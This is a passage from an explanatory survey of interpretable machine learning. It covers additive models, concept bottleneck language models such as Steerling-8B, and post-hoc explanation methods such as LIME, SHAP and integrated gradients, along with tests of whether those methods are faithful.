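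The meaning of a feature can be unclear even in a small model. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, because the records used 0 for any rate that was normal or not measured. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the model's curve in that range isn't based on any patients. A doctor who didn't know about the coding could easily misread the graph, although the graph's odd shape led Caruana and colleagues to discover the coding.

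Koike argues that the curves from EBM and similar programs are often too irregular for people to check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each pair term to a single smooth hill or valley. With 15 such terms, its typical error on the bicycle data was 66, compared with 100 for the EBM with single curves and 49 for the EBM with unrestricted pairs. The simpler shapes should be easier to check, but Koike didn't test this with users.

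### How much accuracy transparency costs

*What explainable AI is, why it matters* describes a trade-off between performance and interpretability, but Rudin calls this trade-off a myth. Recent tests suggest that how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model depends heavily on the data.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that readable models predicted about as well as more complex ones. They compared ten models, including two foundation models for tables, on 442,067 survey responses. Foundation models for tables are large neural networks, trained in advance, that take a table of solved cases and predict new ones without further training. The AUROC was 0.843 for the EBM, 0.844 for the best foundation model and 0.841 for logistic regression. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the best foundation model took 19 minutes. The choice of features mattered far more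 than the choice of model. Removing two features that are often consequences of a heart attack, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05.

We would expect this result from Rudin's account of noisy data, since a questionnaire leaves out much of what causes heart attacks. But the result comes from only one task, based on what survivors reported about themselves.

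Across many tables, black-box models do better on average. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. On this scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to winning 91% of comparisons (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In 2025 the leading neural network had 1,569 points, CatBoost (a black-box method that combines many trees) had 1,489, and a tuned EBM had 1,292. These scores imply that CatBoost would beat the EBM about 76% of the time.

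Elo measures how often a method wins, but not by how much. *TabArena* also reports that the best method on each table had, on average, 14% less error than the EBM and 8% less than CatBoost. A 14% reduction would lower an EBM error of 0.20 to about 0.17. That could matter a great deal to a lender with millions of customers, but much less to a clinic that needs to find mistakes like the one about asthma.

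Foundation models have probably widened the gap. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than combined-tree methods, and *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores over 49 tables of 0.854 for the foundation model TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost. In November 2026, *TabAbax* (2026) listed the foundation model Kumo-Tabular at the top of TabArena with a rating of 1,957. Ratings depend on which methods are compared, so those from different years aren't strictly comparable. Foundation models are also black boxes. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), which describes itself as the first study of TabPFN's internal workings, found only some interpretable structure.

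Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. The rankings are evidence against a broad reading of that claim, though they include tables with different amounts of noise. Transparent models seem most likely to fall behind when the outcome depends on several features at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reaches this conclusion about additive models, but finds them competitive on small tables. A bank can't tell from an average over 51 tables how much accuracy a transparent model would lose on its own data, so it has to run the comparison in step 5.

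### When a readable curve misleads

A curve can show accurately what a model learned and still be misleading about the world. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86, then drops after 100. Caruana and colleagues thought the first jump might reflect retirement or a change of insurance, and the drop probably came from having very few patients that old. Caruana later advised being suspicious of jumps at round numbers, which almost always come from human decisions or policies. Requiring that predicted risk never falls as age rises can correct the drop after 100.

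Correlated features cause a more serious problem. Suppose a table records each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. For a patient with a high fever, three additive models might make these contributions:

| Model | Celsius curve | Fahrenheit curve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| C | +3.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |

If the curves balance this way at every temperature, all three models make the same predictions, so no accuracy test can tell them apart. Yet a doctor who read the Fahrenheit curve in model C would conclude that fever protects patients. The mistake is obvious here because both columns measure temperature, but it would be harder to spot with income and rent, which tend to rise together.

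Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that the columns don't have to be identical. If a curve of one feature nearly matches a curve of another, a model can add the first curve and subtract the second with almost no effect on its predictions. In one test, they generated data in which three features directly affected the outcome. A model given those three had a test error of 0.528. When they replaced one of the three with a feature that had helped to generate it, the error was 0.539, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. Someone who saw only the second model would have named the wrong feature as a direct influence.

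Developers can drop one of two correlated features, but if both are equally good, the choice is arbitrary, and the finished model doesn't show that there was an alternative. Developers can also penalise the model for having correlated curves. Zhang and colleagues tried this on two closely related features and found that the curves became less correlated but still depended on each other in a more complicated way. They recommend giving experts several good models instead of one. If asthma lowers the risk in every model, the pattern is probably in the data, though doctors would still have to work out that intensive care explains it.

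## Building concepts into neural networks and language models

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, an ordinary neural network, estimates a list of concepts that people recognise, such as the wing colour and beak shape of a bird in a photograph. The second, usually much simpler, predicts the answer from that list alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues set out this design for images in 2020. Researchers have since adapted it to language models, where the concepts might be "contract law" or "formal tone".

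### From concepts to an answer

In one of Koh and colleagues' tests, the model graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. In another, it identified 200 species of bird using 112 concepts. The training data gave the right concepts for each image as well as the right answer, and training reduced both errors:

total error = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

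If λ is zero, training does not make the numbers in the middle match the concepts, and the model is an ordinary neural network. Developers can also train the two parts separately, so that the second part learns from the concepts' true values instead of the first part's estimates.

The main benefit of the design is that users can correct concepts. Suppose evening light makes a brown bird look red, and the model labels its wings red. A birdwatcher can change the label to brown, and the second part of the model then predicts the species again. On the X-rays, correcting about two concepts per image reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Corrections only help if the user can judge the concepts, so this is useful to a radiologist but not to most patients.

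The bottleneck made the bird classifier less accurate. An ordinary network got about 18% of the birds wrong, compared with about 20% for a bottleneck whose parts were trained together and 24% for one whose parts were trained separately. The bottleneck loses any information in the photograph that the 112 concepts don't cover. That loss doesn't explain why training the parts together works better, since both bottlenecks use the same concepts.

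### When a concept carries more than its name

Part of the explanation is probably leakage, in which a concept carries hidden extra information. A concept's value is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can hold more information than a yes or no. If two species both have yellow wings, the first part of the model could learn to give one 0.97 for yellow wings and the other 0.93. A user would see "yellow wings" both times, but the second part could use the difference to tell the species apart. Training both parts together encourages this, because it rewards the first part for anything that improves the answer.

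Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones, and its only concepts were whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. On images of other digits, where both concepts are false, it still did clearly better than guessing.

Leakage also interferes with corrections. If a birdwatcher sees yellow wings and changes 0.93 to 1, the concept's value is right, but the hidden information is lost and the model may name the wrong species. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes most of the room for hidden information, but it also discards the model's uncertainty about a blurred photograph.

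Another approach is to add a side channel, which carries extra information to the second part of the model as numbers that don't stand for any named concept. This recovers accuracy, but the model may then rely mostly on the side channel while the concepts look reassuring. Gao and colleagues describe CB-LLM, a language model trained to remove concept-related information from the side channel so that it couldn't bypass the concepts. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept by a list of numbers, which captures more shades of meaning but presumably also leaves more room for leakage.

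Someone also has to choose the concepts, and an expert may leave out some that the task needs. In 2026, researchers at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan instead extracted patterns that a trained image classifier had already learned. They used a model that processes both images and text to name the patterns, then trained a bottleneck on them. These concepts suit the task, but a name may describe its pattern badly because it is added afterwards.

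### Labelling a trillion words with concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds language models designed to be interpretable, released Steerling-8B in February 2026. The model has 8 billion parameters, far more than earlier models of this kind. Its developers describe how they built it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all the evidence about the model comes from people with an interest in its success.

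A concept bottleneck needs training data with concept labels, and no one could label a trillion words by hand. The company built a labelling system that works as follows:

1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and have a language model write 10 to 15 tags for each.
2. Group the 14 million different tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, and discard about 17,000 that don't hold together.
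3. Have the language model name each remaining cluster, then merge those that mean nearly the same thing.
4. Train a smaller model to recognise the resulting concepts, and use it to label the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

The list has 33,732 concepts, including some labels added for tone and other features. Each label applies to a whole passage rather than a specific word, so the training treats a label as correct if the concept is active anywhere in the passage. For example, if a concept's activations at three words are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 93%.

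The labels are noisy. A language model rated how strongly each concept was present in a passage, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62 and the smaller model's labels 2.94. The same language model had written the tags and named the concepts, so its ratings may have been too high, although people rated a small sample about 0.4 points higher.

### Splitting the score of each word

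Steerling-8B fills in blanks in blocks of 64 tokens, instead of always writing the next word. For each blank, its 32 layers produce a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model uses this list directly to give every possible word a score, and words with higher scores are more likely to appear. Steerling first splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + r

Here k is the part due to the 33,732 known concepts, which have labels. The part due to unknown concepts, u, comes from 101,196 patterns that the model learned without labels, and the residual, r, is whatever remains. Each concept has a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the model multiplies by the concept's activation. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at a time.

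The step from hidden state to score is a weighted sum, so the score splits in the same way:

score of a word = k · w + u · w + r · w

where w is the word's own list of weights and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. This is exact, like the sum in an additive model. Suppose the sentence is "The judge read out the final ___" and the model prefers "clause", with a score of 4.0:

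| Part of the hidden state | Contribution to the score of "clause" |
|---|---|
| Contract law (known) | 1.5 |
| Formal tone (known) | 0.7 |
| Unknown concepts | 1.3 |
| Residual | 0.5 |
| Total | 4.0 |

Suppose "clause" has a score of 4.0 and the only other candidate, "sentence", has a score of 3.0. "Clause" then gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³), or 73%, of their combined probability. Removing the concept "contract law" lowers the score of "clause" to 2.5. If "sentence" stays at 3.0, the share of "clause" falls to 38%, making "sentence" the more likely word.

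In practice, removing the contract law concept would also change the score for "sentence", because the concept contributes to every word's score. If it had added 1.0 to "sentence", removing it would leave scores of 2.5 for "clause" and 2.0 for "sentence", and "clause" would still be more likely, at 62%. To explain why the model chose one word over another, a user therefore has to compare the contributions to both words' scores.

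The sum makes only the last step readable. It shows that contract law was active, but not how 32 layers of ordinary neural network arrived at that. Madsen and colleagues say themselves that they don't claim the whole model is understandable. In the paracetamol example, "children's medicine" and "dosage" might contribute as much to a wrong answer of 390 milligrams as to the right one of 177. The missing conversion to kilograms would have happened in the layers beneath, so the list of concepts might not reveal it. (The model also offers two other kinds of explanation, one based on integrated gradients and one on similarity search in the training data.)

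### How much the named concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a word's score comes from concepts by comparing the sizes of the score's three parts. For "clause", known concepts contribute 2.2, unknown concepts 1.3 and the residual 0.5, so concepts supply 3.5 out of 4.0, or 87.5%. The measured average for Steerling-8B was 87.6%, and 89.3% after further training to follow instructions.

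These figures combine known and unknown concepts. The result for "clause" would also be 87.5% if known concepts supplied 0.1 and unknown ones 3.4, but a user could then understand almost none of it. Madsen and colleagues give only the combined figure, so the share from known concepts, which matters most to a user, is unclear.

People can name some of the unknown concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. But people choose these names by examining a finished model, so the names have the same weakness as other after-the-fact explanations.

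A small residual can still decide an answer. If "sentence" had a score of 3.7, "clause" would win only because of the 0.5 from the residual. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had little effect on several tests. This is better evidence than the 87.6% because it measures what the model can do without the residual, though it still doesn't separate known concepts from unknown ones.

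Training without a residual works much worse. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it; guessing would give 25%. The company therefore kept the residual, but this weakens the bottleneck. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, and every word gets the same score as it would without the split. The pressure to use the concepts comes from training, which also removes the residual at random some of the time.

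### Whether the names are right

An exact sum is useful only if a label such as "contract law" accurately describes what the model adds up. Madsen and colleagues tested the labels for 100 concepts. For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine people saw only these words and judged whether they formed a recognisable concept. They said yes in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent in 17%.

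Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other participants had written averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less, so the raters weren't approving everything. The automatic names evidently describe the word lists well, at least in this small sample.

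However, the word lists came from the labelled text, not from Steerling's own activity, so the study checks the labels and not whether the model's quantity for "contract law" carries information only about contract law. To examine that, Madsen and colleagues looked at which words each concept's vector makes more likely. A language model rated how well these words matched the concept's name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. This is closer to what a user needs to know, but a concept could promote the right words and still carry other, hidden information.

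Training can also loosen the link between a concept and its name without affecting accuracy. Early on, the training software often replaced the model's estimates of the known concepts with the true labels, which gives leakage less chance to develop. It stopped doing this by the end because a model in use has no labels to rely on. In a small experiment, phasing the labels out completely during the first stage of training left accuracy unchanged, but the concepts were rated about 2.6 for how well they matched their names, compared with 3.7 when the software kept using labels half the time.

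An anonymous forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. Taken literally, this is wrong about the last step, because the concepts' contributions are part of the score. But earlier layers could reach a decision by other means and then activate concepts that fit it, and the sum would look the same.

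### Steering with a concept

Because each concept has its own vector, a user can try to steer the model towards a concept by adding its vector to the hidden states. Subtracting the vector pushes the text away from the concept. To suppress a concept, the software also lowers the scores of words that the concept promotes. It leaves other words alone, because reversing the concept's entire effect would favour unrelated words. When Madsen and colleagues reversed a concept for publishing, the reversal promoted "problem" and "breakpoints".

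They tested steering towards 72 concepts. A language model gave each text 0 to 2 points for expressing the concept and 0 to 2 for quality, and they combined the two averages with the harmonic mean:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before special training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
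| Steering, after special training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the software added their vectors. The company then trained the model to respond to them. Steering now expresses the concept more strongly than prompting does, but the writing is worse, so the combined scores are about equal. The prompting score comes from the model before this extra training, which might have improved prompting too.

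The exact sum doesn't predict what steering will do, because the software adds the vector several layers before the end and the remaining layers can transform it. In experiments on ordinary language models, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) found a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks depending on its strength. It also found two vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated one. Steerling's special training may make its vectors behave more predictably, but a user who turns up "formal tone" still has to check the text.

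### What the design costs

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. These are the average scores, in per cent, on seven tests of the base models and six tests of the versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Base model | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
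| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model is 5.7 points behind the average of the other five, and the instruction-following version is 11.8 points behind. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the gap with current models is wider.

It isn't clear how much of this gap is due to transparency. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Steerling's training text also contained little mathematics and code, and its developers mistakenly blanked out too many words in the first stage of training. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before they corrected this. LLaDA is probably the fairest comparison because it also fills in blanks and has 8 billion parameters, but it had more training too.

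A cleaner test is to train the same model with and without the concept parts. Madsen and colleagues did this with small models, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per model. They conclude that the concepts impose a small penalty that stays the same as models grow. The concept parts made up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B, and they would make up less than 1% of a much larger model if the list of concepts stayed the same length. However, the company hopes to extend the list to millions of concepts.

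They also used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's error in filling in blanks, where lower is better. The prediction was 2.61 and the actual error was 2.72, which is fairly close given that Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest small model. A simpler formula had predicted 2.25.

The forecast becomes much less certain beyond that. The formula includes a minimum error for models of any size, and the 90% interval for this minimum runs from 0.14 to 2.47. The long concept list also handicapped the smallest models, which makes the error seem to fall faster with size than it really does. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and it means the concept models may turn out to be less promising at large scale than they look.

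Among the small models, the larger ones also recognised the labelled concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. But the schedule for blanking out words and the division between known and unknown concepts, which had both looked harmless in small tests, caused problems in the full training run. In the last third of the first training stage, known and unknown concepts began to carry much more of the same information. Later training reduced this overlap, but it rose again, to a higher level than before, when the company trained the model to follow instructions.

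### Other ways to make a language model readable

Backpack models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, give each word several lists of numbers, called sense vectors. One sense of "bank" might relate to money and another to rivers. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of the words so far, each with a weight that depends on the context. If a developer reduces a sense that links "nurse" with "she", the change affects every sentence where the model uses that sense. The largest Backpack in the original study had 170 million parameters and predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 124 million. As in Steerling, people can read the sum but not the network that chooses the weights.

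B-cos models change the calculation inside a neural network's layers. An ordinary unit responds according to the size of its input and how closely the input's direction matches its own, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit raises the cosine to a power B, so weak matches count for much less. With B = 2, matches of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09. Training then favours units that line up closely with the evidence. The whole calculation for a given input reduces to a weighted sum of the input's parts. Developers can convert existing language models and retrain them briefly, which takes much less computation than starting again. Most tests have used models of around 100 million parameters that classify text, and their accuracy was close to that of ordinary models. The weighted sum shows which words mattered but doesn't name any concepts.

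OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025) address the part that Steerling leaves unreadable. A transformer is the usual type of network in language models. Training forces all but about one in a thousand of the network's connections to zero, so that people can trace the rest. In one model, the researchers found the whole mechanism for ending a piece of text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The mechanism detects the opening mark, notes whether it is single or double, and copies it to the end. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of connections was still unsolved.

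Special designs may also be less necessary than their developers think. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that many units in ordinary networks are active only occasionally, behave predictably and can be described briefly. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that interprets existing models. If the finding holds for the largest models, developers might get much of the benefit of special designs without changing how they build models. They would still need to show that the descriptions are faithful.

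### What would count as evidence at frontier scale

Steerling-8B took about 7.6 × 10²² operations to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, more than 250 times as many, and the largest models since then have used even more. A forecast based on small models isn't enough to establish whether the design works at that scale, especially since two problems appeared only in the full training run of an 8-billion-parameter model.

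The most convincing way to measure how concept parts affect a large model's performance would be to train two models that differ only in those parts, using the same data and the same amount of computation. The developers would have to compare them before and after instruction training, and on long tasks such as programming, because a model with a low average error per word can still make a mistake that ruins a whole program.

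To show how transparent a model is, researchers would have to report the share of each score that comes from known concepts alone. They should also test the model on difficult questions, because it might use known concepts for the topic and style of an answer but rely on unknown ones for the reasoning. They could test for leakage by checking whether a separate program can work out unrelated facts from a concept's activations, such as the writer's sex from the activations of "sport".

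Koh and colleagues' original test would also be worth repeating on large models. An expert would correct a concept the model got wrong, and researchers would check whether its answer improved. For example, if the model mistakes a question about a lease for one about a sale, correcting the concept should change the advice throughout, not just add the word "tenant".

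## Explaining a black-box model after the fact

Most models in use have no readable curves or named concepts, and the people who want explanations usually can't rebuild them. They can still run experiments on a model and compute an explanation from the results. Suppose a bank's black-box model puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.9, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.6. Someone who wants to explain the refusal has four choices to make:

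1. What to explain. It could be the risk of 0.9, the decision to refuse, or the model's behaviour across all applicants.
2. What counts as the absence of an input. A model that expects an income can't run without one, so something has to take its place, such as an average income.
3. Which method to use. Attribution methods divide the output into shares due to the inputs, while counterfactual methods look for a change that would have reversed the decision.
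4. How to test whether the explanation is faithful.

The stand-in for a missing input may look like a technical detail, but it can change which input gets the largest share.

### LIME: imitating the model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a black-box model near a single case with a model simple enough to read:

1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
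2. Create thousands of variants by removing random parts. LIME deletes words and turns patches grey.
3. Run the black-box model on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the model's outputs, so that close variants count most. The weights in the sum are the explanation.

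Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The program classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. The program had learned quirks of the message headers, so it would probably have done much worse on other text.

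Sometimes no weighted sum of parts can describe what the model does. If a classifier labels sepia photographs as "retro", no single patch is responsible, because the colour is everywhere. The model's output may also change too irregularly, even close to the original, for a weighted sum to approximate it. Users can detect a poor match by checking how well the sum predicts the model's outputs on the variants. They also have to choose σ, since a small value leaves few variants that count and a large one includes variants that hardly resemble the original.

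### Shapley values and SHAP

Suppose the refused applicant has missed payments (A) and a low income (B). The model predicts a risk of 0.2 with typical values in place of both, 0.5 with only the missed payments, 0.3 with only the low income, and 0.9 with both. Removing one feature at a time from the full application gives A a share of 0.6 and B a share of 0.4. These add up to 1.0, although the risk rose by only 0.7, because each feature increases the other's effect by 0.3 and both shares include that increase.

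Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, avoid this. They add the features in every possible order and average what each one contributes:

| Order | Added by missed payments (A) | Added by low income (B) |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

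The shares now sum to 0.7, the whole change. For n features, the general formula is

share of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their real values.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on Shapley values and uses the model's average prediction as the output with no features. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties: the shares sum exactly to the change in the output, an absent feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof takes the definition of an absent feature as given, so it doesn't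 show which definition to use.

The computation grows quickly, because 20 features form more than a million sets. Lundberg and Lee therefore sample some of the sets and fit a weighted sum, as LIME does. They give the most weight to very small and very large sets. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that the effect of a single feature is easiest to see in these sets. With these weights, the fitted sum recovers the Shapley values. LIME's usual weights don't, so the two methods can give different explanations of the same decision.

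### How the baseline changes the answer

The values that stand in for absent features are called the baseline. The bank could take them from all applicants, as above, or only from applicants it refused:

| Features with their real values | Baseline: all applicants | Baseline: refused applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Missed payments only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Low income only | 0.3 | 0.8 |
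| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of missed payments | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Share of low income | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The applicant, the model and the risk are the same, but low income now matters most. Most refused applicants have missed payments too, so this applicant's record hardly stands out among them.

The choice of baseline can turn a reason against the applicant into one in their favour. If the model is a weighted sum and SHAP treats the features as independent, each feature's attribution is w × (x − average), where w is the feature's weight, x is the applicant's value and the average is taken over the baseline group. Suppose each extra 1,000 of income lowers the risk by 0.01, and the applicant earns 30,000. Against an average of 40,000 for all applicants, income adds 0.10 to the risk. Against an average of 25,000 for refused applicants, it subtracts 0.05. Both figures are correct, but they compare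 the applicant with different groups, so an attribution is hard to interpret without a stated baseline.

### Integrated gradients

Developers with access to a neural network's internals can compute its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed very slightly. But a gradient can miss a decisive input. Suppose a score rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays constant as x increases further. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score is high only because of x.

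Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the actual input x:

share of i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the score. The baseline matters here too, because if it is an all-black image, black pixels get no share, even when the model recognised a black cat by its fur.

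In theory the shares sum to f(x) − f(b), and developers often use this as a check. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested this on OLMoE, a language model that sends each word through a few of its many sub-networks. Moving along the line from b to x makes the model switch sub-networks abruptly, and the gradient doesn't reflect those jumps. The typical gap between the sum and the true change was 56% with 20 steps along the line, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Keeping the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the gap at 200 steps to 17%.

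The rankings were still useful. Nguyen removed words in order of their shares, and for 91% of the words explained, this changed the output more than removing words in random orders. The size of the gap in the sum check was only weakly related to how well a ranking did. Failing the check is therefore a poor reason to reject a ranking, though it does mean the shares can't be read as exact amounts.

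### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as "approved if income were 3,000 higher". A program searches for the smallest change that brings the risk below the bank's limit of 0.6. Anyone with access to the model can check the result by running the model on the changed application.

Attributions can be a bad guide to what an applicant should change. With the first baseline, income had the smaller share of the risk, but raising it is enough for approval, and the applicant can't undo the missed payments. Nguyen cites a proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at finding changes that would alter a decision. One reason is that attributions compare the applicant with a baseline that may be very different, while the advice depends on how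 the model responds to small changes in the applicant's own values.

Producing a counterfactual requires choosing how to measure the size of a change. Staying two more years in the same job might also lead to approval, and the measure determines whether that is a smaller change than earning 3,000 more. The designers also have to specify which features the applicant can change, or the program may recommend something impossible, such as being younger. An applicant who gets the extra 3,000 by changing jobs will have spent less time in the job, so the model could refuse again. The bank may also have replaced the model by then.

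### The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag

The best-known success of these methods is exposing the horse classifier mentioned earlier. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared the classifier with a neural network on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were highly accurate. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model to give each pixel a share of the output, with the shares summing to the total. The resulting heatmap highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the horse classifier it highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag.

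Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less likely to recognise a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Looking through thousands of heatmaps takes a long time, so they also wrote a program that groups similar ones. It found four ways in which the classifier recognised horses: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the tag in upright pictures, and by the tag in wide pictures. It also revealed a problem in the neural network that people had missed when they looked at the heatmaps. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips that the software had added at the edges to make the pictures square.

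The tag was easy to spot because it was far from the horse. If the classifier had relied on the colour of the horse's coat, the heatmap would have highlighted the horse and looked reassuring. Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that such methods were ineffective at revealing shortcuts that users didn't already suspect, especially hard-to-see ones such as a blurred background.

### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

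The usual test of a feature ranking removes features one at a time, starting with those that have the largest shares, and measures how fast the model's output falls. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall faster than it does when features are removed in random order. The reverse test starts from an empty input and adds the top features first. Both tests need the comparison with a random order because removing or adding almost any feature changes the output somewhat.

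A different test checks whether the explanation depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed its heatmaps. Randomising the weights removes what the classifier learned in training, so a heatmap that stays the same can't explain what the trained classifier learned. In another test, they trained models on shuffled labels, so the models had to memorise the answers.

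Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that uses one of the network's last layers, passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards, produced nearly the same heatmaps whatever the weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of the bird was still visible after much of the network had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative shares had changed completely, which a person looking only at the pictures could easily have missed.

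However, the result depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects and trained separate models to recognise one or the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each model and passed. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to doubt a method, but it doesn't prove the method useless for every task.

Developers can also compare several methods on the same decision. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that the leading methods often disagreed, and that the people using them tended to resolve the disagreements with rules of thumb. Some methods disagree only because they measure different things. In the loan example, removing one feature at a time gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4 while Shapley values give 0.45 and 0.25, and both calculations are correct. Methods can also agree and still be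 wrong, because two methods with the same bad baseline can make the same mistake.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, showed that a test can unfairly favour methods that keep more of the text. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a better result than integrated gradients, which kept 18. Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method kept the same share of the words.

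They then compared eight methods, including their own, on two language models and five sets of texts. In the test that keeps the most important words, every method beat random scores on average, but none was clearly best. In the test that removes those words, their own method had the best average, but on one of the two models random scores beat three of the eight methods. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. This may be because the models need the surrounding words, or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

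### Inputs the model never met

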